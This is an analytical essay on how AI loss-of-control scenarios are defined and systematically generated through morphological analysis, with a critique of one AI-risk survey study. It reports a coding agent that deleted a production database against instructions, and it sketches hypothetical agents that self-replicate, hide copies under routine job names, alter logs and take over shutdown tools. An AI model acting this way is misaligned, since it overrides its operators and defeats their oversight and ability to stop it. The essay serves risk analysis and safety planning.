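# Systematic generation of AI loss-of-control scenarios and what it misses

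## What loss of control means and why analysts list the ways to it

In the study of AI risk, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the worry in the early decades of computing, and legislators and AI companies have now taken it up. There has been no catastrophic case yet, so anyone who wants to prepare for one has to work out in advance how it might happen. Many writers use their imagination and produce a story or an argument. Others fix a set of variables or questions and derive scenarios from them, hoping to leave fewer gaps. The scenarios this method produces depend first on how loss of control is defined, and the main sources disagree about the definition.

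### Rival definitions and a deleted database

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) uses a broad definition in which control is lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The definition sets no minimum harm or duration. The paper is the first brief from the panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, and covers a mid-2026 incident in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers.

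Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs that panel, is also first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which sets a much higher bar for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The new wording includes cases where recovery is feasible but extremely costly, which the older phrase left unclear.

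Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, proposed a spectrum instead of a single threshold. They grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation", the lowest grade, causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. They took the line between deviation and bounded loss from a US government risk assessment, which gives a figure of about $1.4 billion in economic damage, adjusted for inflation. They don't claim that any of these boundaries is exact.

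Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition, as an example from Stix and colleagues shows. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue that the deletion meets this definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not meet the Safety Report's 2025 definition, because regaining control was simple, and it does not meet the 2026 definition either. On Stix and colleagues' own scale, it would be a deviation. It is unclear whether the deletion meets the UN panel's definition. The user failed to direct the agent but could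 still stop it, and "cannot direct, constrain or stop" may mean failing at any one of these or at all of them.

An analyst who starts from the EU wording can list many cases of office software failing to follow instructions, while one who starts from the Safety Report will include only cases in which shutting the system down fails or is extremely expensive. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 is broader still. It includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which, read literally, covers many ordinary malfunctions.

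How broadly to define loss of control depends on what the definition is for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the Safety Report's definition because it limits planning to catastrophic and existential cases. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions lead people to raise false alarms over events that fall short of real loss of control, which breeds scepticism about the whole subject. But a narrow definition draws attention away from smaller failures, which are the only ones anyone has been able to observe.

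### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the people in charge of it by concealing what it is doing, disabling a monitor, or copying itself somewhere they can't reach. In passive loss, people rely on AI for so many decisions, or check its work so rarely, that they keep only formal authority, even though no system resists them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found in their literature review that writers also differ about how quickly control would be lost. Some mean that a powerful system suddenly escapes from a developer's laboratory, while others mean that dependence on AI builds up over years.

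The same review records a disagreement over whether losing control is a harm in itself or only a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The answer determines where a scenario can end. An analyst who treats the loss as the harm can stop when people find that they no longer govern the system, while one who treats it as a hazard still has to explain how anyone gets hurt.

A person can also start the process deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malice, the belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to AI systems as possible motives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also allows for deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems, and it counts both active and passive loss of control. The Safety Report covers only active loss in its section on loss of control and discusses over-reliance mainly in a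 separate section on human autonomy. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method.

These exclusions also affect the scenarios. The Safety Report names three factors that loss of control would require: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists nearly the same three, but replaces the propensity with a "misaligned goal" (one that conflicts with what people intend). Scenarios built by varying these factors will always involve active loss. They will leave out cases where a society drifts into dependence on well-behaved software, because that requires no misaligned goal.

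Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a related complaint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. This is somewhat unfair, since the panel gave neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson of the incident. But it is a good warning for anyone listing scenarios, because if the AI system is the only actor in every one, a negligent manager or a rushed release can appear only as background.

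### Scenarios, pathways, threat models and forecasts

In an invented example, a cloud-computing company lets an AI agent manage its servers. The agent copies itself to machines elsewhere, and when staff switch off the original, the copies keep running. This is a scenario, a description of one way events could go. It becomes a pathway when it is set out as an ordered chain of steps, in which the agent gains permission to open accounts, rents machines, copies itself and survives the shutdown. A threat model adds the causes. In this example, training may have rewarded the agent for keeping servers running regardless of the consequences, and the company may have nobody reviewing new accounts. A forecast attaches a probability, and usually a date.

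Most authors in this field don't make forecasts. Stix and colleagues give no likelihoods for the scenarios they collected, and the UN panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss. This is sensible because every detail that makes a scenario more useful to a planner also makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. Without likelihoods, though, the length of a list doesn't indicate how great the danger is.

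Stix and colleagues counted a passage as a scenario only if it either narrated in detail the events leading to the outcome or gave an abstract but highly detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. A bare assertion that AI might end civilisation would not qualify. The EU code has a looser definition. Its glossary describes a "systemic risk scenario" as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. The code calls the work of specifying pathways "risk modelling" because its drafters wanted to avoid confusion with "threat modelling" in cybersecurity.

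### What the lists are for

Scenarios help developers choose tests. Checking whether a model can copy itself to new servers is worthwhile if someone has described a route to harm in which that ability matters, so Stix and colleagues want pre-release tests to follow threat models for the setting where the system will be used. Companies also need scenarios when they write safety frameworks, which set out how they will judge and limit risk. A template from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives developers sample language for scenarios, risk levels they would find unacceptable, evaluations and mitigations.

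Writing out a pathway to loss of control identifies early steps that monitors can watch for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly suggests tracking precursor abilities such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. Emergency planners use scenarios differently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its scheme on the distinction between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain, because a recovery plan makes sense only where recovery is possible.

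### What the law now asks of developers

California law now requires some of this work. The act known as SB 53 states the legislature's concern that large models pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, in a passage quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must publish a framework describing their approach to safety and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its own models are due every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

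Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include the loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The deleted database would not count as this kind of incident.

The EU code is far more specific about scenarios. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

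A company that signs the chapter must first identify the systemic risks of its model. It compiles candidates from broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and examines their nature and sources. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For every risk identified, the company must then develop "appropriate" scenarios, but it decides for itself how many to write and how detailed to make them. It must base its risk modelling on those scenarios, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk, so under the code the scenarios eventually feed into something like a forecast.

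The chapter gives explicitly non-exhaustive lists of 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 features of a model's configuration or surroundings that might give rise to risk. It does not prescribe a method for generating scenarios from them. Taking one item from each list gives 1,820 combinations, most of them no doubt uninteresting, and the company must decide how to sort through them. The definition of loss of control also biases the search toward the model itself. The possible origins it names, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal, are all things a model is or does. The definition omits over-reliance by the public, although "level of human oversight" is among the 13 features.

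Scenarios also affect how much scrutiny a model receives. When testing a model, a company must match the skills of the attackers or misusers in the relevant scenario, so a scenario with a weak adversary permits a weaker test. A company may also treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and skip some duties such as giving outside evaluators free access after release, if among other things it does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. A company that imagines fewer scenarios will find this condition easier to meet, although that alone does not secure the exemption, because benchmark scores and known differences between the models must also support it.

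### Reasoning without a case

Older safety fields had accidents to study. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, notes that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage risk through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. No catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, so there is none to study. If people could not regain control after the first one, there might be nobody able to apply its lessons. There have been smaller incidents, but the panel's summary says that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. Experts also disagree about how relevant these incidents are to a catastrophe. Some consider severe loss of control implausible, while others think it could plausibly result in human extinction.

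The list therefore has to come from reasoning, and less of that reasoning has been written down than one might expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among its main evidence gaps. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had outcomes concrete enough for their cost to be estimated, and these are the ones they plotted on their spectrum.

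When an analyst produces a longer list, we can ask about its coverage, which is the share of some set of possibilities that the scenarios include. The figure is meaningless unless someone states the set. A company could write scenarios that involve every one of the 14 capabilities in the EU code and report full coverage of them, yet have no scenario of passive loss.

Covering all the ways control could fail is a different matter, because nobody has a complete list of them. Some are unknown unknowns, possibilities that analysts have not thought of and so cannot assign a probability to. Whether a given training method will produce a power-seeking model is uncertain, but it is not an unknown unknown, because people already debate it and can assign it a probability. The EU code partly allows for unlisted possibilities by requiring model evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected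 behaviour. Such testing can reveal surprises in the model being tested, under conditions that somebody thought to set up.

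## How morphological analysis builds scenarios

In morphological analysis, analysts derive possibilities from a table instead of thinking them up one at a time. They choose the dimensions that describe a problem and list the values each can take. They then form every configuration (one value from each dimension) and discard those whose values contradict each other. Each remaining configuration outlines a possible scenario.

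### From telescopes to policy

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky began promoting morphological analysis in the 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes a 1948 exercise in which he listed the attributes of telescopes, such as the recording device and what the optics do to the light. Multiplying the number of options for each attribute gave the number of possible telescope types. In 1962 Zwicky used six dimensions to lay out 576 theoretically possible propulsion systems.

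According to Ritchey's *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (1998), Zwicky called this "totality research" and wanted it to find all the solutions to any problem without bias. The procedure had five steps: state the problem concisely, find every parameter that might matter, build the box of combinations, scrutinise everything in the box, and put the best solutions into practice.

Examining every configuration is feasible for 576 engines but impractical for 100,000 policies. A consistency check reduces the work by judging pairs of values and discarding every configuration that contains an impossible pair. Tom Ritchey, who worked at Sweden's defence research agency, calls this "cross-consistency assessment" and credits Russell Rhyne, in California, and Ute von Reibnitz, in Switzerland, with developing it independently. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) reports that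 the agency developed advanced software for the method in 1995 and that Ritchey has since directed more than 100 projects with such software.

### Choosing dimensions and values

Suppose a group of analysts asks how people could lose control of an advanced AI system, counting both active and passive loss. They settle on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Route | active; passive |
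| Place | internal use; public product; leaked copy |
| Agency | one system; many copies; different systems interacting |
| Speed | days; months; years |
| First failure | detection; decision; ability to act |

Place is where the AI runs: inside the company that built it, in a product on sale, or on somebody else's computers after a leak. Speed is the time from the first sign of trouble to the loss of control. The first failure is in detection if nobody noticed the trouble, in decision if people noticed but did not decide to act, and in ability to act if they tried to act but could not.

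A real project would take much longer to reach such a table. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, recommends a working group led by an outside facilitator with no stake in the result. He keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate them. He also advises listing every possible value, including dubious ones, because the later steps will show which have no use. A value that nobody lists at this stage cannot appear in the result.

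In some dimensions the values exclude each other, and in others they can occur together. For example, control can be lost over days or over years, but not both, while a system can run inside its developer and in a public product at the same time. Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) allows both kinds of dimension as long as analysts define them properly. The simplest way to count configurations requires exactly one value per dimension, so the group should define "place" as the place where control is lost first. Allowing any combination of places would give that dimension seven options instead of three, which would more than double the number of configurations in the table.

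### Why pairs are cheaper to judge than configurations

Write v₁, v₂, … vₙ for the numbers of values in n dimensions. The number of configurations is their product:

C = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

The example has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 configurations. To check them by pairs, the group compares every value with every value of every other dimension. The number of judgements is therefore a sum, with one product for each pair of dimensions:

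D = Σ (vᵢ × vⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

Route has two values and the other four dimensions have three each, so pairing Route with each of them requires 4 × 6 = 24 judgements. Those four dimensions form six pairs among themselves, with nine judgements each, which adds 54 for a total of 78.

A new dimension multiplies the configurations but only adds to the judgements. If the group added a sixth dimension with three values, C would triple to 486. They would have to compare each new value with the 14 existing ones, so D would rise by 42, to 120. Every further dimension of that size triples C again, which is exponential growth. D grows only quadratically, because it can never exceed half the square of the total number of values. Ritchey tabulates the difference for dimensions with four values each, and some of the rows are these:

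| Dimensions | Pair judgements | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

In a small table, the group could read all 162 configurations almost as easily as it could make 78 judgements. A table with nine dimensions has too many configurations for anyone to read, but making the 576 judgements is still possible, if tedious.

### Judging the pairs

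For each pair of dimensions, the group first asks whether one directly limits the other. If it doesn't, Ritchey leaves that block of the table blank. If it does, the group asks of each cell in the block whether its two values can coexist. Ritchey marks a good fit with a hyphen, a possible but doubtful pair with a K and an impossible one with an X. The judgement is symmetrical because it concerns only whether two values can occur together, not whether one causes the other.

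There are three kinds of reason for an X. A logical contradiction follows from the meaning of the words. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme in the 1990s, giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicted building shelters only in the largest cities. An empirical inconsistency rests on what people know about the world. A disaster-planning study in Kobe, Japan, which paired types of hazard with ways of reducing risk, ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody can yet do so. A normative constraint rests on what people find acceptable. Swedish fire chiefs and engineers objected to supplying rescue services with specialised equipment but not the training to use it, which is possible but bad policy.

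Ritchey allows only logical and empirical judgements at first, so that a group establishes what is possible before discussing what is desirable. For loss-of-control scenarios, it is probably best to leave out normative judgements altogether, because the list of scenarios is meant to include things that should not happen, and analysts can easily mistake "no responsible company would release that" for a fact about what companies will do.

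In the example, suppose the group puts an X on passive with days, based on the empirical judgement that people do not come to depend on AI that quickly. This removes every configuration that contains both values. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of these, because the other three dimensions have three values each. The group then rules out passive with leaked copy, reasoning that people would not hand over their decisions to a stolen system. This pair also appears in 27 configurations, but nine of them contain days and were already removed. The second X therefore removes only 18 more, leaving 117.

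Both judgements are open to challenge. A company in a hurry might hand most of its operations to AI agents within a week, and thousands of businesses might build on a leaked model without caring where it came from. A cautious group would mark the pairing of "passive" with "leaked copy" as K. Kempf notes in a bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), that Ritchey's supporting software can switch configurations with a K on and off. The group would then have 117 or 135 configurations, depending on the setting. Because a single cell can affect the results this much, Ritchey tells groups to record the reason for every judgement that isn't obvious, and to do it during the session, before they forget.

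### How the check goes wrong

The first attempt at the check often shows that the table itself is poor, which is why Ritchey calls the step a "garbage detector". In the example, the group would probably get stuck on the pair "leaked copy" and "one system". If a thief runs one copy while the original still runs at the developer, that could count as one system or as many copies. The group has to settle this before judging the pair, perhaps by counting only the systems that are out of control.

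A group can also remove too many configurations. Ritchey warns that beginners tend to look for contradictions in every block. Two dimensions may limit each other only through a third, and a group that also marks a direct contradiction between them counts the same limit twice. Place and speed, for instance, are both tied to route. An analyst who associates leaked copies with active escape, and active escape with speed, might put an X on the pair "leaked copy" and "years". This would delete nine configurations, including one in which a stolen model spreads slowly and unnoticed for years.

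Another mistake could delete an entire route. Someone may object that passive loss has no "first failure", because nothing fails at any particular moment, and put an X on the pairing of passive with each of that dimension's three values. Every passive configuration would then disappear, although nobody in the group thinks passive loss is impossible. Ritchey's software prevents this by requiring an extra value, such as "none of the above" or "not relevant". He calls the resulting range of values "exhaustive", but makes clear that it doesn't list every conceivable case. The extra value is a residual class that keeps the passive configurations in the table without describing how passive loss begins.

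Ritchey's rule for merging values suits scenario work badly. He says analysts can merge two neighbouring values that receive the same marks throughout, because he considers them too close to distinguish. In the example, months and years receive the same marks because neither conflicts with anything. An emergency planner would still want to keep them apart, since people have far longer to respond over years than over months.

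### From configurations to scenarios

Once the group has removed the impossible pairs, it can use the table to answer questions. If it fixes the route as passive, 36 configurations remain. All of them take months or years, and none involve a leaked copy. If it fixes the place as leaked copy, 27 configurations remain, all of them active. Ritchey calls a table used this way an inference model, because analysts can treat any dimension as the input and read off what is possible in the others.

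A configuration becomes a scenario when someone writes it out as a sequence of events. For example, one configuration combines the values "active", "internal use", "many copies", "months" and "detection". In a scenario based on it, a developer runs a coding agent on its own servers. The agent starts extra copies of itself under the names of routine jobs, and nobody checks what those jobs are doing for four months. By the time an engineer does, the copies control the tools that would shut them down.

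Analysts would probably have thought of that configuration anyway. The method is more useful for configurations that look odd at first, such as the combination of "passive", "internal use", "different systems interacting", "months" and "decision". This might describe a developer whose AI agents write the code, review it and report on each other's work. The managers realise they no longer understand the process, but keep postponing the decision to slow it down. No system has rebelled and nothing has leaked. Ritchey asks groups to stay open to such strange combinations while they look for contradictions, and admits that the two tasks seem to conflict.

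The check typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of the configurations, by Ritchey's estimate. In the example it removes only 28 per cent, but the group may still have done it well. Ritchey notes that scenario models of the distant future often keep most of their configurations, because developments that far ahead are hard to rule out with confidence. His *Outline for a Morphology of Modelling Methods* (2012), which classifies modelling methods, excluded only blatant logical contradictions and went from 64 configurations to 42. Analysts have no catastrophic case to study and so have little evidence for empirical exclusions, which makes a very short list of remaining configurations more suspect than a long one. The group need not write out all 117, since software testers have ways of choosing a few combinations that still include every permitted pair of values.

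### What the method guarantees

The table produces every combination of the listed values, which is what Zwicky meant by "complete, systematic field coverage". Kempf's claim that with such a table "it is just not possible to forget anything" is true only of combinations. Analysts can still forget a value or a whole dimension, and then every scenario that depends on it will be missing.

Ritchey says in his 1998 paper that morphological analysis may help people find combinations they would otherwise have overlooked, and that its output is no better than its input. He also argues that analysts can trust it for problems that mathematical and causal models cannot handle, because it alternates between taking a problem apart and putting it back together, as science does. This is weak support, since a group can do that for weeks and still have started with the wrong dimensions.

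Ritchey makes a better case for traceability. Anyone who disagrees with the list of 117 can find the two judgements that removed the other 45 and dispute them, which is rarely possible with an essay about the dangers of AI. He even calls the process reproducible "in a certain sense" and mentions trials in which different groups judged the same table. The article does not report how closely the groups agreed. All the groups started from the same dimensions, so the trials could not show whether separate groups would choose similar ones, which matters more for coverage.

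### Contradictions among three values

A configuration can pass every pair judgement and still make no sense. In Kempf's example, a holiday can combine any two of ten days away, a total cost under €500, and an all-inclusive hotel, but combining all three is not realistic.

The loss-of-control table has a similar problem. It is hard to believe that a leaked copy would remain the only one for years, because whoever has it can duplicate it. Yet any two of these three values are plausible together: a single leaked copy might run for a few days, a single system might slip out of a company's control over years, and leaked copies might cause trouble for years. Three of the 117 configurations contain all three values, and no pair judgement can remove only those three. For example, ruling out the pairing of a leaked copy with a single system would also delete six reasonable configurations.

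The group could also judge triples of values, but the example has 216 triples and only 162 configurations, so reading the configurations would be quicker. Kempf found that larger tables can have the same problem and suggests judging triples only where three dimensions seem likely to conflict. The holiday table had six dimensions and 16,200 configurations, which 397 pair judgements cut to 4,641. Judging 678 selected triples then reduced the number to 1,786, so more than 60 per cent of the holidays that had passed the pair check contained a triple that Kempf judged inconsistent. Kempf concedes that this table suited the extra step unusually well, but the result still shows that a configuration can pass the pair check without being coherent.

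Rhyne's answer was to read every surviving configuration. This was easy in one of his studies, where the pair check had cut 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100. It would also be feasible for 117 configurations.

Kempf expects few contradictions among three values if the dimensions are independent. But Ritchey deliberately accepts overlapping dimensions because they reveal conflicts between stakeholders' positions, and he objects to "enslavement to orthogonality", the insistence on removing every overlap at the start. Dimensions for loss of control will almost certainly overlap, since the speed of events depends on where a system runs and how many copies there are. Analysts should therefore expect to read the surviving combinations themselves to find any remaining contradictions.

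### A configuration has no order in time

Ritchey classifies morphological models as non-directed and non-causal. A configuration lists conditions that hold together, but it doesn't give the order of events, which a pathway also needs.

In the coding agent scenario, the agent might first copy itself and later alter the logs to hide the copies. Or it might first alter the logs to hide a failed task, face no consequences, and then copy itself. Both stories fit the same configuration: active, internal use, many copies, months, detection. But an alarm that detects new copies would give early warning in the first story and late warning in the second, so a company choosing its monitors needs to know the order of events.

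Analysts can build some sequence into a table by making each stage of a process a dimension. Zwicky did this with energy conversion. In Ritchey's simplified version, the dimensions are the energy's initial form, transmitted form and stored form, and each has the same five values. The combination "kinetic, electrical, chemical" describes hydroelectric power that charges a battery, and "chemical, thermal, kinetic" describes an internal combustion engine that drives a flywheel.

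"First failure" partly serves the same purpose in the loss-of-control table. The group could add a "second failure" dimension with the same three values, which would triple the table to 486 configurations. But they would have to fix the number of stages in advance, while real pathways vary in length and can loop back on themselves. They would also still have to explain why one stage led to the next, and in doing so they may find that a configuration that looked consistent has no plausible beginning.

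### Surviving the check does not make a scenario likely

The analysts mark a combination with an X if they consider it impossible. The marks don't show how likely the other combinations are, so near-certain and very unlikely ones look the same among the 117 that remain.

The numbers of active and passive configurations don't measure how likely each kind of loss is, because they depend on how the group divided up the dimensions. There are 81 active configurations and 36 passive ones, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. If the group split "days" into "hours" and "days", and ruled out passive loss with both, there would be 108 active configurations and still 36 passive ones. The ratio would rise to 3 to 1, although the group would have learned nothing new about AI.

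Scoring consistency on a finer scale still doesn't measure how probable a scenario is. Von Reibnitz used a scale with five levels. Parmenides EIDOS, a software package that Kempf describes, takes a score from −3 to 3 for each pair of values and ranks configurations by their average score. A high average means that the values fit together well, but the scenario can still be very improbable, for instance because it requires a leak from a company that guards its models closely.

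Analysts who want probabilities need a different kind of model, such as a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that influence it. Ritchey notes that a group already planning to build one can skip the consistency check. But the network requires numbers, such as the chance that a developer notices unauthorised copies within a month, and nobody has them for most of the cells in a table about loss of control. Ritchey warns that when analysts stretch what they know to fit a model that requires better information than anyone has, the results risk being completely arbitrary.

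## How morphological analysis has been applied to AI risk

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), researchers at the National Intelligence University in the United States, added likelihood ratings to morphological analysis. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, later published in the journal *Futures* (2023), they described the arrival of advanced AI using 14 dimensions. They surveyed experts on how likely each value of each dimension was, then used software to turn the ratings into four futures. Later grids for AI risk have been much smaller.

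### Fourteen dimensions and two ratings

Six of the dimensions concern technological change, three concern the social setting and its risks, and five concern control. The table below lists two average ratings after each value, first for impact on society and security, then for likelihood.

| Dimension | Values (impact, likelihood) |
|---|---|
| Capability | low (0.41, 0.27); moderate (0.47, 0.62); AI ecology (0.32, 0.66); AGI (0.74, 0.51) |
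| Diffusion | decentralised (0.40, 0.49); multipolar (0.56, 0.66); centralised (0.75, 0.38) |
| Take-off | slow (0.20, 0.33); moderate uncontrolled (0.60, 0.55); moderate competitive (0.50, 0.55); fast (0.88, 0.45) |
| Paradigm | current (0.76, 0.50); new (0.34, 0.60); hybrid (0.42, 0.72) |
| Accelerant | compute overhang (0.71, 0.56); new insight (0.30, 0.71); embodiment or new data (0.47, 0.54) |
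| Timeline | under 20 years (0.78, 0.42); 20 to 40 years (0.59, 0.66); over 40 years (0.34, 0.43) |
| Race dynamics | cooperation (0.13, 0.37); isolation (0.60, 0.49); monopolisation (0.71, 0.63); arms race (0.86, 0.67) |
| Dominant risk | misuse (0.71, 0.62); failures (0.68, 0.74); structural (0.58, 0.61) |
| Technical risk | misaligned goals (0.70, 0.74); power-seeking (0.84, 0.65); inner misalignment (0.56, 0.57) |
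| Safety techniques | current ones scale up (0.34, 0.42); new approach (0.55, 0.69); custom for each system (0.76, 0.53) |
| Actor | coalition of states (0.15, 0.38); country (0.39, 0.60); institution (0.77, 0.70); individual (0.56, 0.31) |
| Region | US and Western Europe (0.20, 0.78); Asia-Pacific (0.66, 0.54); elsewhere (0.53, 0.27) |
| International governance | weak (0.73, 0.44); moderate (0.34, 0.49); strong (0.15, 0.43) |
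| Corporate governance | decreasing (0.79, 0.39); increasing (0.29, 0.54); ideal (0.12, 0.49) |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system as capable as people in every domain. An AI ecology is a network of interacting systems that together reach human or superhuman ability. Take-off is the speed at which AI becomes more powerful. In a fast take-off, a system at roughly human level improves itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Diffusion is multipolar if leading companies in several countries reach advanced AI at about the same level. A compute overhang exists when a new algorithm could get far more out of existing hardware. Inner misalignment means that developers specify the right objective but the trained system pursues another.

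Kilian and colleagues sought respondents at universities, AI companies and existential-risk organisations, among defence and intelligence analysts, and through online forums and conferences. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. Ratings varied much more among respondents with only basic knowledge than among the others.

Respondents gave fast take-off, an arms race and power-seeking AI the highest impact ratings. They rated ideal corporate governance lowest, just below international cooperation. The impact scale therefore seems to measure something close to danger. Respondents rated development in the US or Western Europe most likely, followed by misaligned goals and system failures. They rated low capability and development outside the main regions least likely, and development by an individual only slightly more likely.

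The paper sometimes gives the likelihood ratings as percentages, but they can't be treated as probabilities. The ratings for the three timelines, which should be mutually exclusive, add up to 1.51 rather than 1. One reason is that respondents had to rate each value separately. Another is that the definitions overlap, since "under 20 years" covers arrival before 2040 and "20 to 40 years" covers 2035 to 2070.

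### Fifteen million combinations and 1,120 pairs

The study's workflow had five steps. First, the researchers collected the ratings and listed all the values along both sides of a matrix, so that each cell represented a pair. Second, they removed inconsistent pairs and averaged the ratings of the two values in each remaining pair. Third, they analysed the values as a network to look for groups with correlated ratings. Fourth, they used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar scores. Finally, they wrote a narrative for each resulting future.

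They say that the grid has 47 values, but their results table lists 46. Four dimensions have four values each and ten have three, so the number of configurations is

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

This is exactly the total they report, and it fits 46 values.

The next figure is harder to explain. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, the researchers were left with 1,120. But 46 values produce only 981 pairs across different dimensions, even if nobody removes any:

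(46² − 4 × 4² − 10 × 3²) / 2 = 981

The explanation may lie in the appendix, which lists three further values under the heading "Superintelligence scenarios", including the internet becoming intelligent as a whole. Similar entries appear in the network analysis. If these three values formed a fifteenth dimension, there would be 49 values and 1,119 pairs across dimensions, one short of the reported number. The consistency check would then have removed no pairs across dimensions, which is plausible because the paper's only example of an inconsistent pair is a value matched with itself.

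Each of the 15,116,544 combinations is a full configuration of 14 values, whereas each of the 1,120 pairs fixes only two dimensions and leaves the other twelve open. The pair of AGI and competitive take-off, for example, appears in 944,784 configurations. In Ritchey's procedure, analysts use judgements about pairs to rule out whole configurations and can then examine those that remain. Kilian and colleagues instead fed the pairs themselves into the clustering algorithm. No person or program checked a full configuration at any point in their workflow, so the 15 million figure gives only the size of the grid.

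### Why an average cannot test consistency

The paper's scoring example pairs AGI, rated 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, with competitive take-off, rated 0.50 and 0.55. The pair's scores are the averages of these ratings. Its impact is (0.74 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.62, which the paper gives as 0.6, and its likelihood is (0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53.

If we treat the likelihood ratings as probabilities, the chance that both things happen is at most 0.51, which is the chance of AGI alone. It is at least 0.51 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.06, because the chance that at least one of them happens can't exceed 1. Any value in this range is compatible with the survey, but the score of 0.53 is above it. This would happen with almost any pair, because the probability that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their probabilities, and the average is usually larger than that.

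To find out where in the range the answer lies, the researchers would have needed to ask how likely a competitive take-off is if AGI arrives. Their survey asked only about each value separately, so two people could give identical ratings even if one thinks AGI would make a competitive take-off almost certain and the other thinks it would rule one out.

This is a problem even if the ratings aren't probabilities. Low capability means that AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, and fast take-off means that it becomes superintelligent within days. The two contradict each other by definition, yet their average likelihood is 0.36, higher than the 0.30 for low capability and slow take-off, which fit together naturally. If the researchers had marked the contradictory pair with a single X, as Ritchey's method requires, they would have removed 944,784 configurations.

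The network analysis looks at relationships between values. It found one group that leaned towards slow or widely distributed development and another that leaned towards fast, centralised development. But the ratings may be correlated because some respondents are pessimistic about everything, so the correlations are weak evidence that the events themselves would occur together.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, finds that scenario development has become more sophisticated, but methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios remain limited.

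### Four clusters because the researchers chose four

The researchers grouped the pairs with k-means, a standard algorithm in which the user sets the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With k = 4, it divides almost any data into four groups, including data with no natural groups.

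Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters are user-defined and mention anything from two to ten as options. They don't report a test of whether four fits the ratings better than three or seven. The algorithm also puts pairs together because their scores are similar, so two pairs can share a cluster even if they could never occur in the same world. The authors then assigned values to the four groups according to their scores and wrote these futures:

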